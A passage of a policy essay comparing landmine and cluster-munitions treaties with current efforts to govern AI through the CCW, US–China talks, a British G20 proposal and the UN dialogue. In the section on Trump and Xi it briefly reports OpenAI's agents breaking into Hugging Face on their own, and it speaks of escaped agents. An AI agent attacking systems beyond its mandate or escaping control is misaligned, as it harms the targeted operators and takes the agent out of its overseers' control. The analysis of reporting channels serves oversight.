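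Mantilla built his theory from this one case, which he chose partly because everyone already regarded the treaty as weak, so the case can't also test the theory. He mentions other agreements that may fit, including the Copenhagen climate accord of 2009, but doesn't examine them as closely. He had no Soviet archives, so his account of Soviet motives comes mostly from Western papers. He also doesn't explain why similar campaigns sometimes produce nothing.

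The theory only works if powerful governments fear embarrassment. The superpowers did in the 1970s, but governments may fear it less now, when a president can reject international rules in a speech and expect support at home. The theory also depends on private motives, which outsiders can rarely see at the time. They may be unable to tell an honest compromise between governments that disagree from a face-saving one until the archives are opened.

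### Leaving the consensus forum

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on landmines in 1996 but couldn't agree to ban them. Canada then invited the countries that wanted a ban to negotiate one elsewhere, and 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

Cluster munitions followed the same path. These are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter smaller bombs, some of which fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. Grip's *Limiting conventional arms for humanitarian reasons* describes how six countries tried and failed in 2006 to persuade the CCW's members to negotiate binding rules. A month later Norway invited governments that were ready for a new treaty to Oslo. It stated openly in its letter that the talks would take place outside the CCW and aim for a ban,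 so governments that wanted neither had little reason to come. The group first met in February 2007 and finished the treaty in only 15 months. In December 2008, 94 countries signed it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and the United States did not join.

The largest military powers did not join these coalitions, but some members gave up large stocks of weapons. Germany had declared 67 million of the small bombs and Britain 39 million, and each had destroyed more than half by the middle of 2011. By then, 87 countries had reported destroying all their stocks of landmines under the Ottawa treaty.

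In 2007, the Oslo talks also led the United States to reverse its opposition to negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW* by Article 36, a British group that campaigns against such weapons. Once other countries were writing a ban without the United States, it had reason to want a weaker agreement in the CCW, where it had a veto.

### The protocol that failed in 2011

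The CCW's members considered a draft of that weaker agreement in November 2011. Article 4 would have banned the use, purchase and storage of cluster munitions made before 1 January 1980, except for a few for training and research (United Nations, 2011).

| Cluster munitions | Draft CCW protocol | Oslo treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Made before 1980 | Banned | Banned |
| Made in 1980 or later | All usable for up to 12 years, then only types that meet technical standards | Banned |

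The cutoff could affect only countries that still kept weapons at least 31 years old. The United States was the main one to say how much it would lose. It claimed the draft would affect more of its own cluster munitions than the Oslo treaty would affect in all its members' stocks combined. If American officials were counting the small bombs, the US total would be more than 106 million, since Germany and Britain alone had declared that many. Russia had inherited Soviet weapons but published no figures, so outsiders couldn't tell how many the cutoff would have affected.

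Yet the number overstates what the Americans would have given up. Grip notes that the draft matched existing American policy in important ways and would have imposed few new conditions. In 2008 the Pentagon had adopted a policy against cluster munitions that failed to explode more than 1% of the time, so many of the old weapons were already being phased out. Similarly, Britain thought the text would ban a rocket-delivered type that it no longer owned, according to Article 36's *Assessment of UK position in relation to draft Protocol VI* (2011).

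A country whose stocks all dated from after 1980 would have lost nothing at first, but Pakistan still objected because it suspected that the date and technical standards favoured certain countries' manufacturers. The proposed limit, like the spray-can ban in the early ozone talks, was easiest for governments that had already met it.

Members of the Oslo treaty, which bans cluster munitions, were the strongest opponents of the draft protocol. Norway and others thought a new treaty that permitted some of these weapons would undermine the ban. The Arms Control Association's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes a criticism by Jakob Kellenberger, the ICRC's president, that the draft would let armies use, until 2026, all cluster munitions made since 1980. Brazil and India argued that weak rules were better than none. Germany had joined the Oslo treaty but also saw value in a protocol as a step towards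 a ban.

On the last day more than 50 countries opposed the text, and the talks collapsed. Countries that had left the forum to escape other governments' vetoes had come back and used the veto themselves. This kept the ban's message clear but left the main producers without any specific rule. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much the ban influenced countries that hadn't joined it.

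### What the bans did to outsiders, and who left

The early signs were mixed. Singapore stopped exporting cluster munitions to buyers who might use them indiscriminately, and the United States suspended exports of types that failed more than 1% of the time. South Korea set a similar limit on its own purchases. In 2011, FICHL, a forum for research on humanitarian law, noted that several governments outside the treaty had denied accusations of using cluster munitions. The treaty did not bind these governments, so their denials suggest that they feared the stigma.

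These governments may also have had other motives. An army has reason to avoid bombs that fail to explode, because its own soldiers may have to cross the same ground. Production continued, and South Korea allegedly sold cluster munitions to Pakistan despite its restrictions.

The stigma proved weaker in a major war. Russia and Ukraine both used cluster munitions after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The Pentagon had already dropped a deadline for giving up its less reliable cluster munitions in 2017, and the United States began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. In November 2024 it also approved sending anti-personnel mines.

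Some members then decided that the bans had become too risky to keep. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster-munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which had never joined either treaty. They had accepted limits anyway, and kept to them until they thought an attack had become more likely.

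These departures only partly support the view that competition eventually breaks an agreement. Most members stayed, and the five countries that left did so openly, giving the required six months' notice, so their neighbours could prepare. The same notice period would be much less useful in AI. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were only about six or seven months behind American ones, so a government that gave notice and prepared to race could overtake a rival soon after its obligations ended.

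### Autonomous weapons return to the same forum

For more than a decade, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Their opposition was enough to stop it because the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

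The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that governments hadn't agreed to start negotiating one immediately. The month before, in a UN General Assembly committee where no single country has a veto, 163 countries had supported negotiations.

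As in the 1970s, governments sent a difficult question to experts and put off deciding whether the answer would bind anyone. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, officials canceled some formal sessions because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The United States and Russia resisted binding rules openly this time, whereas the diplomats Mantilla describes took care never to be seen opposing them. The two-year mandate may be a face-saving agreement or the most that honest opponents would accept.

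Supporters of a ban could again negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. Some observers and former military officials told governments to be ready for this. Such a process might also attract countries that would give something up by joining. Ukraine is fighting a war in which autonomous weapons have raised concern, yet it was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The recent departures from the landmine treaty suggest that Ukraine would find it hard to stay in a ban that Russia refused to join.

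### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The bilateral talks between the United States and China move faster. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Besides the dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump and Xi promised at the September meeting to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's summary, which gives a date for the next round of talks but doesn't define an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would respond on each side.

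A working channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure on their own, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. The researcher Christopher LaRoche saw no clear way for Washington to prove otherwise. But officials can use the channel to report only what they know, and OpenAI was slow to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own tests. The channel would work much better if developers had to report escaped agents to their governments immediately.

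The November understanding that humans should take part in military decisions is also unfinished. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they still have to decide which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

On November 20, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or dates. The day before, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed any "globalist" regulation. The two positions are consistent if he objects mainly to the forum. He may accept a limit he negotiates with Xi but reject the same limit from a body in which smaller countries have a say.

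Xi's preferences are less clear. In Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In September he had called for "consensus-based" governance at a meeting of the BRICS group of emerging economies. Thorbecke, in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, took this to mean that the United States shouldn't decide the rules alone, and doubted that Beijing would accept a pause set by Washington.

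A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI improving at explosive speed could develop goals at odds with people's and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on this risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But the essay doesn't call for a slowdown or commit China to anything, and *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. It does weaken one argument against an agreement, that Chinese leaders would never take the danger seriously enough to negotiate. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", the kind of work that a limit on internal use would restrict.

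### Britain's G20 compact and the UN dialogue

On November 30 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree on an AI compact in 2027. He cited a letter in which the UK's AI Security Institute said, with much uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he also admitted the world couldn't wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027.

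Britain's proposed compact would cover four areas, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. It would call for people to be able to intervene when a system goes wrong, for developers to report risks and incidents, and for independent experts to be able to evaluate models. It would also encourage useful applications while limiting misuse. Britain doesn't intend the plan to stop AI development, and so far no other government is bound by it.

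The G20 includes both the United States and China, but its members work by consensus and its declarations aren't law. The AI principles it adopted in 2019 are explicitly non-binding. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or a rivalry. Turobov sees this as proof that cooperation is possible. It might equally mean that governments left out whatever they disagreed about, which is easy to do in a non-binding text.

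Britain has also spoken of a regulatory "coalition of the willing", which, unlike the G20, could go ahead without Trump's approval. On December 4 executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies came to Buckingham Palace, where King Charles presented principles on responsibility for harm from AI. The National reports that the principles weren't designed to shape future regulation, so the companies risked little by attending.

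The United Nations reaches the most countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member. The dialogue covers only civilian uses and can't impose rules. Its main value is representation. Business Standard's *An AI compact* (2025) reports that, by the UN's count, only seven countries took part in all the major AI governance initiatives and more than 100 took part in none. Those countries use AI built elsewhere, so other people's decisions determine which risks they face.

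| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide | Result by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 member countries | Binding rules, if no member objects, for the countries that ratify them | Two more years of work on autonomous weapons |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Whatever both accept | An agreed incident channel, an understanding on military decisions, and guardrails without details |
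| G20 | Large economies, including both AI powers | Declarations that aren't legally binding | Principles from 2019 and a British proposal |
| UN dialogue | All UN members | Nothing binding | A place to talk and a panel of experts |

None of these forums has produced a limit on training frontier models or on using them for research.

### Starting with two powers or with many

*Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, argued for a binding agreement between the United States and China before their September meeting. It called for strict containment of models that improve themselves, joint warning systems, and outside audits before release. The case for such an agreement is that these two governments could restrain nearly all of the leading frontier AI developers, and each would have only one other government to persuade. The draft treaty led by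 the United States and China would start with the same two countries for this reason.

Two parties can also give each other access that they would never give to 128 parties. But both have to want an agreement, and nobody else can put much pressure on them. Trump believes that the United States is at least a year ahead and has said that a leader doesn't share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks this confidence makes Trump more willing to talk, but considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A deal that depends on two presidents' friendship could end when either leaves office.

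Members of a wide coalition can agree on demanding rules without waiting for the United States or China, and they can embarrass states that refuse to join. The Oslo talks on banning landmines drew in the United States in 1997, although it came to seek a weaker rule. But a coalition can't bind states that stay out, and this weakness is more serious for AI than it was for mines. Clearing minefields made a country's own people safer whether or not the United States joined the treaty. If a country with no frontier AI developers bans frontier training, it gives up nothing, and its people face the same danger as before from models built elsewhere.

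Such countries can refuse to buy AI or to supply what is needed to build it. Governments that buy AI could reject models whose developers won't admit independent evaluators, much as members of the Montreal Protocol stopped buying CFCs from non-members. A boycott would immediately leave their own agencies with worse AI, and nobody knows how many governments would accept that to enforce such a rule. On the supply side, the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes advanced chipmaking equipment, so tracking every new chip from the factory would be difficult without Dutch help.

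Coalitions and two-state talks suit different parts of an agreement. A coalition could begin with common tests and incident reports, which don't need a superpower's permission. Britain has already offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute in evaluating models. A cap on training or internal use needs both the United States and China to agree. Even then, they would need other countries to stop developers from moving abroad, and those countries would be more likely to help if they had had a say in the terms.
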